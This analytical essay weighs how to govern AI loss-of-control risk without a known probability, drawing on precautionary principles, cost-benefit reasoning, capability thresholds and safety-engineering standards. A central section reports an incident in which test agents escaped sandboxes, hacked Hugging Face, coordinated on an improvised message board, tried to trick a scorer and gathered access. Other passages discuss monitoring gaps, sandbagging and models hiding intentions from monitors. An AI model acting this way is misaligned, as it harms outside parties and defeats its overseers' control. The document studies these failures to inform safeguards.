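Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which a United Nations conference adopted in 1992, calls on states to take a precautionary approach. When serious or irreversible damage threatens the environment, it forbids them to use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures.

Principle 15 is fairly modest. It removes an excuse for delay, but it covers only grave threats and doesn't require any measure that costs more than it is worth. Other versions of the precautionary principle go much further. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) quotes the United Nations World Charter for Nature of 1982, under which an activity should not proceed unless people fully understand its possible harmful effects. The Wingspread Declaration, which environmentalists issued in 1998, puts the burden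 of proof on whoever proposes an activity. Either rule, applied strictly to AI, would probably stop the development of the most capable models, because nobody fully understands what they might do.

The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) allows officials to invoke the principle when a scientific evaluation can't determine the risk with sufficient certainty. They must first have identified a potentially dangerous effect, and the evaluation must be as complete as possible. The document deals with the environment and with human, animal and plant health, so it applies to loss of control only by analogy.

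Officials may then decide to do nothing, fund research, make a recommendation or pass a binding law. Any measure they adopt has to meet six conditions. It should be proportional to the level of protection they have chosen, treat comparable cases alike and be consistent with earlier measures in similar fields. Officials should also examine the costs and benefits of acting and not acting, review the measure as the science develops, and be able to assign responsibility for producing the missing evidence.

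These conditions don't require a probability. In its discussion of world trade rules, the European Commission accepts that a risk assessment can include unquantifiable factual or qualitative information. It also distinguishes the precautionary principle, which applies mainly to managing risk, from the caution scientists use when they assess data. On this view, a scientist can report weak evidence for loss of control without exaggerating it, and a regulator can still decide that the possible harm calls for a safeguard.

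A regulator may know far less about a model than its developer does, so it matters who has to provide the evidence. EUR-Lex's summary *The precautionary principle* explains that officials may require a producer to prove that a product isn't dangerous, but must decide this case by case. A developer that plans to give its agent wide access to its codebase could, for example, have to show which systems the agent can reach. Requiring proof that no future model will ever escape control would amount to a ban, because no developer could provide it.

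Uuk and colleagues apply this moderate form of the precautionary principle. They conclude that "weakly plausible" evidence of a potentially catastrophic property calls for a structured search for better evidence and sustained investment in the ability to test models.

### Safeguards that do harm

The best-known objection to precaution is that safeguards also carry risks. Sunstein argues that a strong precautionary principle is paralysing because regulation, inaction and everything in between can endanger health or the environment. In his view, the principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook some of these dangers.

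He attributes this partly to how people think. They dislike losses more than they like equal gains, so they notice the harm a new technology might do and forget the benefits they would lose without it. They find unfamiliar dangers more alarming than familiar ones, focus on examples that come easily to mind, and may think about how bad an outcome would be but neglect how unlikely it is. They also tend to consider one problem at a time and miss the wider effects of regulating it. Film plots and news reports about AI systems escaping control could easily produce such errors.

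Taking this objection seriously means counting a safeguard's side effects as part of its cost. If H is the harm a safeguard is expected to cause, the break-even probability becomes (C + H) / (e × L). If the limits on agents also caused $2 billion of harm by delaying useful research, their break-even probability would rise from 1% to 11%. If the harm came to $20 billion, as much as the limits could save in a disaster, they would not be worth adopting at any probability.

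Side effects can reverse the result of minimax regret too. Suppose the monitoring software that comes with the limits could give criminals a way into the developer's systems and so cause $30 billion of damage. If that happened, the developer would regret adopting the limits by $30.2 billion, more than the $19.8 billion it could regret by skipping them. Under the rule, the developer should then skip the limits, however unlikely the break-in was, so the result depends on who lists the possible outcomes.

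Sunstein's objection is much weaker against moderate precaution. He accepts that regulators don't need to be certain of harm, and that spending money to prevent an unlikely disaster can make sense, as with terrorism. The Commission already asks officials, in its guidelines, to compare action with inaction. His argument therefore counts against anyone who invokes precaution to avoid that comparison, but it gives a developer no reason to leave its agent with unnecessary access.

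It is a serious problem for measures with large side effects. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss nonproliferation, or limiting how many organisations can obtain powerful AI, for example by requiring licences or prohibiting developers from publishing their models' weights. This could help contain a superintelligence, because governments would have fewer developers to watch. But it could also concentrate power in a few companies, create single points of failure and leave everyone else with weaker defences. If the harm from concentrated power is as hard to estimate as the harm from losing control, the break-even formula has unknowns on both sides and may not show whether nonproliferation is worthwhile.

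### Very small chances of vast losses

The formula can also give absurd results when L is enormous. If someone values the loss at $1 quadrillion, the break-even probability for the limits on agents is one in a million. If they treat extinction as an infinite loss because it would prevent all future lives, the break-even probability is zero. Any safeguard with some chance of working would then be worth any finite price, and the same reasoning would justify paying a fortune to a stranger who threatened a terrible enough catastrophe. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that cost-benefit analysis tends to reach absurd conclusions when it involves infinities.

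Such reasoning can just as easily support the opposite choice. Suppose the chance of extinction is one in a million and a safeguard removes a fifth of it, a reduction of one in five million. A one-in-five-million chance that the safeguard itself would cause extinction, perhaps by weakening the defence against some other threat, would cancel that benefit. Nobody could tell whether chances this small were real.

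Money is also limited. A government that spent $0.2 billion on each of 1,000 imaginable catastrophes would need $200 billion, so the requirement for some evidence matters, even if that evidence yields no probability. Autonomous replication is a better candidate for spending than an alien invasion because researchers can describe how a model might copy itself and test some of the steps, although the results so far conflict.

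A developer can justify cheap safeguards without appealing to extinction. The limits on agents already pay for themselves if the probability of a $100 billion loss is 1%, and a loss of that size would count as bounded on the scale of Stix and colleagues. The developer can then treat the possibility of something worse as an additional reason. If a safeguard is worthwhile only when its supporters assume a nearly infinite loss, a sceptic can fairly ask for better evidence.

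### Safeguards that may not work

The calculations so far take e as known, but developers may know as little about how well a safeguard works as about how likely the harm is. If the limits on agents remove 2% of the risk instead of 20%, the break-even probability rises from 1% to 10%. If they remove only 0.2%, the break-even probability reaches 100%, and the limits would be worth their cost only if disaster were certain without them.

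A safeguard can still be worthwhile despite this kind of uncertainty. Suppose the limits are equally likely to remove 40% of the risk or none of it. The average reduction is 20%, and the break-even probability is still 1% because the expected benefit is proportional to e. This holds only if the limits are no more likely to fail in the situations where disaster is most likely.

With AI, they may well be. Limits might work against careless agents but fail against a model clever enough to get round them or talk people into removing them. Suppose the limits remove 40% of the risk from careless agents and none of the risk from clever ones. If clever agents account for 90% of the total risk, the limits remove only 4% of it, and the break-even probability is 5%. A developer that had tested the limits only on careless agents would overestimate their value tenfold.

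Narayanan and Kapoor raise a broader version of this problem. They argue that the effects of AI policies are uncertain in direction as well as size, so a measure might increase the risk it was meant to reduce. Minimax regret is little help here, because skipping a safeguard that could possibly prevent the harm carries a large potential regret, even if the safeguard almost certainly won't work.

A developer that acts without knowing the probability should therefore at least be able to explain how the safeguard would stop the harm and what could make the safeguard fail. For some measures this is fairly easy. An agent without a network connection can't send the developer's code to another computer over the internet, even if it tries. A promise to train the agent to behave well is much harder to assess.

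### Resilience and limits on permissions

Measures that people with opposite views of AI can accept are especially attractive under deep uncertainty, and Narayanan and Kapoor recommend looking for them. They reject expected-value calculations for AI policy, partly because they think forecasts of the risk have no sound basis. They want policymakers to prefer *robust* policies, which remain helpful or at least harmless if the assumptions behind them are wrong, and to avoid restrictions on freedom that people can reasonably reject.

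Their main proposal is resilience. Following work by Marchant and Stevens on governing new technologies, they argue that risk analysis and precaution suit AI poorly because its dangers are hard to establish before people use it. A resilient society prepares so that it can limit the damage from a shock and keep functioning. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a companion to the essay, contrasts resilience with "the false comfort of prediction".

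Some resilience measures protect institutions such as the free press. Others build the capacity to respond, for example through research on risks, transparency requirements and technical expertise in government. Narayanan and Kapoor also support early warning systems, defences against known dangers, compulsory reporting of harmful incidents, and legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers. They call all of these "no regret" policies because they expect them to help however AI develops.

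Under the break-even formula, a policy is "no regret" if its other benefits at least equal its cost. If the limits on agents cost $0.2 billion but also prevent $0.15 billion of ordinary faults and thefts, their net cost is $0.05 billion and their break-even probability falls from 1% to 0.25%. If they prevent at least $0.2 billion of such losses, they are worth adopting even if loss of control is impossible. People can often check how large these other benefits are.

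Stix and colleagues are more concerned about loss of control, but they also avoid relying on a probability. They focus on the conditions in which people use a system because researchers disagree about which capabilities could cause a loss of control, which smaller skills make them up, and how much of each would be dangerous. People can decide where to use a system and what it can access without settling these disagreements.

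They propose limits on three things. The *deployment context* is the use of a system in a particular setting. A military system that transcribes archive documents is much less dangerous than one that helps to select targets. *Affordances* are the resources through which a system can affect the world, such as an email account or internet access. *Permissions* determine what it may do with them. For instance, a system might be able to read posts on a social media site without permission to publish any.

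Stix and colleagues recommend checking before deployment how a failure could spread to connected systems. They would also remove any affordance the task doesn't require and keep permissions to the minimum, known in computer security as the principle of least privilege. They advise repeating the review at set intervals and whenever the risk changes. They would reject the use of AI in a few settings, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever its benefits.

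AI research is on their list of high-stakes settings, along with the military and critical infrastructure, so the coding agent would deserve close attention. Its developer could let it propose changes but leave the final decision to an engineer. The agent also doesn't need to edit its own activity log, and removing that ability would protect the monitor, the reviewer and the automatic shutdown, which all depend on the log. The developer can take both steps without estimating how likely the agent is to misuse its access.

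But limits make an agent less useful when it needs the access to do its work. An engineer who approves every change may catch more mistakes but will also slow the work down. Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to give systems wider access, and they think more advanced systems might persuade people to loosen the limits or find ways round them. They therefore think the approach is useful now and in the near future, but possibly not in the longer run. In the formula, C could rise over time while e falls.

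The two approaches overlap considerably. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to remain in control of important decisions and see existing institutional checks as layers of protection against misalignment. Giving AI systems minimal permissions is consistent with that view. Stix and colleagues recommend monitoring and emergency response plans, which would make a society more resilient.

They disagree more about how far to trust ordinary incentives to keep AI safe. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations won't give a system important responsibilities until it has performed reliably in less critical ones. In their example, a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible breaks traffic laws on the way, and its owners shut it down and redesign it long before anyone would put it in charge of a factory. This argument is convincing for a clumsy system, but less so for one that behaves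 well until it has more power. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such deception an engineering problem and point out that defenders can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to help detect it. It is still unknown whether these methods will keep up with more capable models.

The two approaches differ most on open models. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously favour releasing them, along with more competition and a variety of regulators, because wider access helps defenders and prevents a concentration of power. They acknowledge that these measures could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and they leave these measures off their "no regret" list. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't enforce limits on permissions when other people run the model on their own computers, and it practically can't undo the release. The unknown probability matters a great deal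 here, because openness may be the better policy only if loss of control is very unlikely.

Resilience also can't replace prevention for every degree of loss. A country may recover from a bounded loss if its hospitals and ports can operate without the affected systems, but only measures that make the event less likely help against strict loss.

### Waiting for evidence

Many opponents of AI regulation say they would support stricter rules if there were better evidence of harm. When California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, he said that regulation must rest on empirical evidence and science. Seventeen researchers argued that policies involving large commitments should address only risks that meet a high standard of evidence. Casper and colleagues agree that evidence is indispensable, but argue that setting the standard too high can prevent governments from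 getting the evidence they need.

Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. *Substantive* regulation limits what developers may do with AI systems, while *process* regulation limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is process regulation. Casper and colleagues concede that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation. But they argue that it is a reason to adopt process regulation, because process rules produce information and usually cost much less than substantive ones.

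Their 15 proposals include registering the most capable systems with the government, assessing risks internally and through independent experts, monitoring systems after release, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. None requires the government to decide in advance which danger is most likely. They also defend using thresholds based on computing power or cost to decide which developers must register. These thresholds are crude proxies for danger, but a mistake would usually mean only unnecessary paperwork.

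Without such rules, companies may have good reasons not to produce evidence. In 2023, users found that Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes became aggressive and threatened them. Microsoft fixed the problems, but according to Casper and colleagues it never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers also commonly advise companies to be careful about putting dangers in writing, because opponents could use the documents in court. A government that waits for evidence before requiring disclosure may therefore be relying on companies to volunteer information that could harm them.

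Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence about AI with the tactics that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used to delay regulation. The comparison is a fair warning about motives, but it doesn't show that the present evidence is sufficient. By 1964, the US Surgeon General had linked smoking to lung cancer. No comparable evidence exists for strict loss of control, and people with no financial interest can reasonably point this out.

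Developers might object that 15 sets of requirements would be a heavy burden. Casper and colleagues reply that large companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to meet some of the most demanding ones. This is a good answer for those companies, but it doesn't do much to address the burden on a smaller developer that made no such promise. Another objection is that disclosure could lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers. The same information could also persuade them that a feared risk was small.

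The two sides agree more than the debate suggests. Casper and colleagues quote an earlier book by Narayanan and Kapoor as one of the calls for evidence-based policy, but Narayanan and Kapoor now recommend "evidence-seeking policies" themselves. They want policymakers to count the information a policy would produce as one of its benefits, and they favour monitoring how people use AI and how it fails.

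But rules that produce information don't necessarily make a system safer. One of the 15 proposals would require developers to document whether they have procedures for shutting down their most capable systems. A developer could comply by reporting that it has none. Casper and colleagues expect scrutiny from the public and the courts to discourage that answer, and they would let courts compare a developer's documents with those of its competitors. That pressure would be weak if the competitors had no shutdown procedures either.

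## What happened when safeguards depended on measured capability?

The capability thresholds in AI companies' frameworks are a compromise between acting at once and waiting for evidence. If tests show that a model has reached a threshold, the developer applies the safeguards it promised. For example, the developer of the coding agent could promise to add a second monitor if the agent gets more than one in ten hidden flaws past a reviewer in tests, and avoid paying for one otherwise.

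The rule protects people only if the test gives roughly the right answer before the model can do harm, and somebody acts on the result. An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 raised doubts about all of these conditions.

OpenAI's policy requires safeguards at two levels of capability. OpenAI does not release a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. In cybersecurity, a Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target from a general instruction. A model below Critical that stays inside the company therefore triggers few of these requirements. OpenAI never intended to release the model that drove the July incident and had not classified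 it as Critical.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which AI agents must find and exploit weaknesses in software. Some agents used GPT-5.6 Sol and others an internal research model of similar scale. They worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with no direct internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that agents got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for solutions to the test. Agents that should have worked separately also shared discoveries on a message board they had improvised on one of OpenAI's servers.

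Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI examining how the agents had behaved. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). About 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 took part in the attack, according to *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026). A summary by Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents found a way to cheat on every ExploitGym task within four hours, then spent days trying to trick OpenAI's scorer into accepting it. This was pointless, because the scorer did not make the check they were trying to get past.

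Tasks that may have been impossible seem to have contributed. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier, as the table shows. Most of the details come from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

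| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team noticed an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious network activity, which staff traced to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4 to 7 July | Heavy agent activity knocked out the shared server | Staff took it offline, blocked known weaknesses and resumed cyber tests |
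| 8 to 13 July | Agents regained internet access and broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity on its own systems |
| 19 to 21 July | A new alert led OpenAI's staff to the agents | OpenAI began stopping the tests, told Hugging Face and disclosed its involvement |

### Why nobody was watching

OpenAI already had software that reads a model's chain of thought, the working notes it writes while reasoning, and flags signs of misconduct, but it was not running on the July tests. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

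OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and major training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. Harry Booth, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, wrote that models under evaluation run on a separate system that is "not monitored by default".

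These explanations are compatible, since a company that expected more of the model might have counted its tests among the riskiest work. But they point to different remedies. If staff misjudged this particular model, a better estimate of its abilities could have led them to switch on the monitor. If OpenAI routinely left evaluations out of monitoring, even an accurate estimate might have changed nothing.

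In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) explained that it had also deliberately turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity, because it wanted to know the most the models could do in the test. That is a good reason to turn off filters, which would lower the score, but not to do without a monitor that only alerts staff, since the monitor doesn't affect the score unless somebody steps in.

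The if-then rule is weakest during testing. A developer has to let a model use its full abilities to find out whether it needs safeguards. This is a large risk, because the model may first act dangerously during the test, before any result has triggered those safeguards.

### What OpenAI changed

In August, OpenAI made monitoring mandatory for all evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by reward) in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For Astra, the more capable model it was developing, monitoring is required for all tool use. Simple detectors check every token (fragment of text) the model produces and pass suspicious cases to more expensive automated investigators. The system is meant to alert people within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another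 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June, by contrast, the test had continued because staff saw no need to stop it.

The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models. The overhead is less than a fifth of OpenAI's total computing power; if the monitored work took up a quarter of the total, the overhead would be 5% of the total. OpenAI also tightened its sandboxes, paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

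OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But the company improved the monitor's ability to spot this kind of misconduct after learning what had happened, so it might do worse with something unfamiliar. The agents also wrote openly about their plans, and OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to fool human reviewers. As AFP's *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026) reports, OpenAI's own research in 2025 found that a model that knows it is monitored can learn to hide its intentions in its reasoning.

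The new requirement is still an if-then rule, because somebody has to judge whether a model is as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI had rated that model only High in cybersecurity, so monitoring now starts well before a model reaches Critical. OpenAI would leave a Critical model unmonitored only if it underestimated the model's capability by a wide margin.

### Should OpenAI have measured better or waited less?

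One argument against making safeguards wait for measurement is that monitoring would have been useful whatever the model scored on ExploitGym. The score also leaves out much of what made the agents dangerous. In tests after the incident, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to break into surrounding systems could fall more than a hundredfold when it worked with the instructions and software that customers get. A threshold based on the most a model can do would require the same safeguards with or without them.

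Others may conclude that OpenAI needed better measurements. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), Pachocki wants the company to be "extremely confident" that it understands the range of its models' capabilities and can measure them. Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, argues in Ramesh (2026), *When the sandbox won't hold*, that OpenAI relied on a static assessment made at the start of the test. He thinks developers should reassess a model whenever it gains new abilities or access during a long task.

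OpenAI's later review of one training run that had contributed to the research model found that the model increasingly probed its surroundings for ways to cheat, and that training sometimes rewarded it for doing so. OpenAI has since built a test that gives models a chance to attack nearby security systems instead of solving their assigned task. OpenAI reported in September that GPT-5.6 Sol, run without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of tests. A similar result in June would have been a strong reason to watch the July evaluation closely.

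OpenAI discovered the model's growing tendency to cheat by running its monitoring software over old records of the model's reasoning, so monitoring was how it measured this kind of behaviour. A developer that waits for evidence of misconduct before it starts monitoring may never collect that evidence. The argument for better measurement therefore also supports monitoring sooner.

Neither change would have been enough by itself. OpenAI's staff already had evidence in late May and an alert in June, but the tests continued. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* reports that the company often ran several evaluations at once and that employees struggled to keep up with the data. They might not have acted on another alert either. OpenAI has since drawn up rules on who must respond, who can stop a run and who can restart one, and these may therefore matter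 as much as the monitor.

People may also disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold, even after it has done something dramatic. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several safety experts said the models seemed to be Critical, which would have obliged OpenAI to halt their development until it had specified suitable safeguards. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, agreed but acknowledged room for dispute. The threshold refers to flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws the agents had exploited were serious enough. OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's question about this, and later called Astra the first model it had designated as Critical.

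A similar dispute arose over the safeguards against misaligned models that a High cybersecurity rating should trigger. In February, critics accused OpenAI of omitting these safeguards for an earlier model. The company replied that they were required only if the model also had long-range autonomy, a capability for which it had set no threshold. Johnson argued that agents able to attack Hugging Face over several days clearly had that autonomy.

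### The limits of the case

The incident is weak evidence of how often AI agents would do this in ordinary use, because OpenAI had told the agents to look for ways to exploit software, removed the usual filters and given some of them far more time to reason than its customers can buy. Gary Marcus, in *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, called the result a kind of upper bound. He also took some comfort that the system was trying to cheat on a test and had not set its own high-level goals. OpenAI's later findings weaken this reassurance slightly, since some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began gathering access and information that might help the group.

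The incident was not a strict loss of control either. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor, told Scientific American that the agent had not really run amok. The agents obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data, but Hugging Face stopped the activity on its systems and OpenAI shut down the tests. On Stix and colleagues' scale, this looks like a deviation, though a serious one. Some agents refused to join in and described the attack as unethical in their reasoning.

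Similar incidents have occurred elsewhere. Anthropic revealed in late July that three of its models had entered the systems of three organisations without permission during testing, and the UK's AI Security Institute had incidents in 10 of its 122 runs. METR has documented dozens more cases across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. These cases make it unlikely that the problem was limited to OpenAI, but calculating a rate would also require the number of runs in which nothing went wrong. METR wants companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers.

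### Safeguards unless a test rules the danger out

A developer can also reverse the if-then rule and apply the safeguards unless its tests rule out the dangerous capability. An unclear result then leads to more protection instead of less.

OpenAI based its safeguards for Astra on measured capability. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities. It hadn't finished its evaluations, but it began monitoring all of Astra's agentic work and paused any internal activity that did not meet stricter security controls. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra was Critical. If it had waited for that conclusion, the new controls would have started 25 days later.

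Those weeks also show why tests can be inconclusive. Astra scored 100% on an existing test of its ability to exploit known security flaws, but it might have seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 more recent flaws. It also asked experts to try the model on a well-protected browser and operating system, where the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws.

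Anthropic had applied the same reasoning in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 safeguards. These are stricter protections against theft of the model and against its use to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model needed them, but it could not rule out the need as it had for earlier models.

Suppose a developer tests 20 models, two of which have a dangerous capability. The test finds the capability in one of them, rules it out in 13 harmless models, and is inconclusive for the other six, including the second dangerous one. Under the if-then rule, the developer applies safeguards to only one of the dangerous models. Under the reversed rule, it applies safeguards unless the test rules the danger out, so it protects seven models, including both dangerous ones, but five of the seven don't need safeguards.

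Better tests are still valuable under the reversed rule because they reduce the number of models that get unnecessary safeguards. They also become more attractive to the developer, since vague tests leave it paying for precautions it may not need, rather than letting it put off expensive precautions as the if-then rule does. However, sandbagging could still lead the developer to rule out a capability that the model has.

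The developer also has to decide how much evidence is enough to rule something out. Astra never attacked the nearby security systems in the test that GPT-5.6 Sol failed 56% of the time. If OpenAI had run that test 100 times, a model with a true attack rate of about 3% would still have had a 5% chance of never attacking. With 20 runs, a model with a rate of about 14% would have had the same chance. Capability tests have the same limitation, so a developer that required absolute proof could never exempt a model from the safeguards.

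The safeguards for Astra delayed parts of the model's development and release. A significant number of research projects had to wait until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems, though it moved safety and alignment projects first. OpenAI warned that the extra checks might also slow or stop users' legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the limits will also prevent some agencies and businesses from using Astra to repair weaknesses in their own systems. This could leave those organisations less safe if attackers can get similar abilities elsewhere.

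The consequences of an inconclusive test depend on the safeguard. Monitoring a harmless model wastes some computing power, but halting its development could waste the whole project. If a developer had to halt whenever it couldn't rule out a Critical capability, and no available test could settle the question, the halt might never end. OpenAI avoided this by letting work on Astra continue wherever that work met the stricter controls. OpenAI then had to judge whether those controls were good enough without knowing how likely Astra was to get around them.

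## How can safeguards be judged adequate without an estimate of the risk?

Anyone who wants to mitigate loss of control without measuring the risk will have the same difficulty as OpenAI with Astra. They have to decide which safeguards to adopt, whether those safeguards work, and when they have done enough.

Suppose the developer of the coding agent can add one safeguard to a monitor that catches 95 of 100 planted flaws. On its own, a second monitor catches 96 of the 100, while human reviewers catch only 80. But the second monitor works in much the same way as the first and catches just one of the five flaws that the first one missed, while the reviewers catch four. Adding the reviewers therefore leaves one flaw undetected, compared with four if the developer adds the second monitor.

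The developer can find this out without knowing how often the agent will insert flaws of its own. But it needs some idea of how often to decide whether missing one flaw in 100 is good enough. If the agent tried ten times a year, about one flaw would get through every ten years, but if it tried 10,000 times a year, about 100 would get through every year. A developer can therefore use tests to choose between safeguards, but not to decide when its safeguards are good enough. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have the same problem, because they can't directly measure the chance of their worst accidents either.

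### The limits of testing

Engineers have traditionally wanted software that lives depend on, such as flight controls, to have a failure probability between one in ten million and one in a billion for a mission of one to ten hours. In 1993, two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no practical amount of testing could confirm such a low probability.

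If software fails at a constant rate of λ times per hour, the chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). A tester who wants 95% confidence that the true rate is below λ needs a failure-free run so long that software with that rate would have had only a 5% chance of completing it:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T ≈ 3 / λ

For a rate of one in a billion per hour, T is about 3 billion hours, or 342,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would still take 342 years. Butler and Finelli's example is ten times as strict, with one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. On average, a single unit would run for 1.14 million years before failing, and 10,000 units would take 114 years to produce one failure.

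Fixing bugs as they turn up doesn't shorten the testing enough. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, a program's chance of failing on a given input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Combining separately written programs would help if they failed independently, but a few shared mistakes could make a joint failure far more likely, as with the coding agent's barriers. Butler and Finelli point out that experiments can't confirm independence at such low failure rates, so engineers who assume it rely on another claim they can't test.

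Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year. If someone starts out considering every failure rate equally likely, and then sees software run for T hours without failing, they should give it a T / (T + t) chance of running for another t hours without failing. After 1,000 hours without failure, that chance is about 95% for the next 50 hours, 50% for the next 1,000, and 0.1% for the next million. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that people can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

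Modest claims can still be useful. A developer can show with 95% confidence that a monitor misses fewer than one in 1,000 planted flaws if the monitor catches about 3,000 in a row, which is feasible. The general limit also has exceptions. The testing time in Butler and Finelli's example falls from over a million years to 1.3 years if the program receives only one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

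Time may be less of an obstacle to testing AI agents, because developers can copy them cheaply. Butler and Finelli assumed that testers could rarely afford more than ten units of an expensive flight system, but a developer that could run a million copies of an agent would reach 3 billion hours in about four months. The main obstacle would be external validity, because the result would apply to real use only if the agents' tasks and surroundings were realistic.

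### Rigour in place of a failure rate

Aviation authorities work around the testing limit by requiring more rigorous development for software whose failure would do more harm. Under DO-178C, the main standard for software in civil aircraft, engineers first work out the worst that could happen if a piece of software failed. Its developers must then meet 71 objectives if the result could be catastrophic (Level A), 26 if the effect would be minor (Level D), and none if there would be no effect on safety.

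Many of the objectives concern checking, and at the higher levels someone other than the programmer must do more of it. Level A also has especially strict testing rules. For example, if the software applies a brake only when the wheels are turning and the aircraft is on the ground, testers must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself.

IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, separates random hardware failures from *systematic* faults. Engineers can use records of similar parts to estimate how often hardware will fail from wear. Systematic faults are design mistakes, including software bugs, that cause a failure whenever the conditions that trigger them occur. To prevent them, the standard sets out design and checking methods that become more demanding as the required level of safety rises.

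This lets developers stop once they have met every requirement for their level. But that stopping point is a convention, and meeting 71 objectives doesn't prove that software fails less than once in a billion hours. Ladkin (2005) thinks people should stop claiming ultra-low rates of dangerous failure that they can't demonstrate.

Developers who follow a convention may also stop adding safeguards too early. British safety engineers aim to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which roughly means adding safeguards until the next one would cost far more than its benefit justifies. Ashmore argues that where engineers can quantify software reliability, those who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce the risk further.

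This approach is attractive for loss of control because it starts from how severe the harm could be and doesn't require an estimate of its probability. A developer could require stricter checks for an agent that can change its codebase than for one that drafts emails, even if it had no idea how likely either was to misbehave.

### Defence in depth

Nuclear engineers also rely on *defence in depth*, the use of several layers of protection in case some fail. They try to prevent faults, correct those that occur, control accidents, contain radioactive material if the reactor is damaged, and protect people nearby if any escapes. Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, quote the American nuclear regulator's principle that nobody should rely exclusively on one layer, "no matter how robust", and recommend the same for frontier AI.

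Nuclear engineers do calculate probabilities for many accidents. The layers are there partly to protect against accidents that those calculations leave out or get wrong. But layers can share a weakness, as the coding agent's safeguards did when they all depended on one activity log. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut off the plant's outside power, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of the backup generators. The number of layers is therefore poor evidence of safety unless somebody has looked for events that could defeat several at once.

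### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Flight software follows written requirements, and inspectors can trace each one to the code that carries it out. A language model's behaviour comes mostly from training, so no line of code corresponds to "don't hide changes from the reviewer". Testing every condition in the program that runs the model would reveal very little about what the model will do. Inspectors could still use these methods on the parts that people design, such as permissions, backups and the shutdown system.

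A capable agent may also recognise tests and look for gaps in the defences around it, which reactors and autopilots don't do. A monitor that caught 3,000 planted flaws in a row might do much worse against an agent that had learned what the monitor looks for. The calculation behind the 3,000 assumes a constant chance of a miss, which nobody can rely on here.

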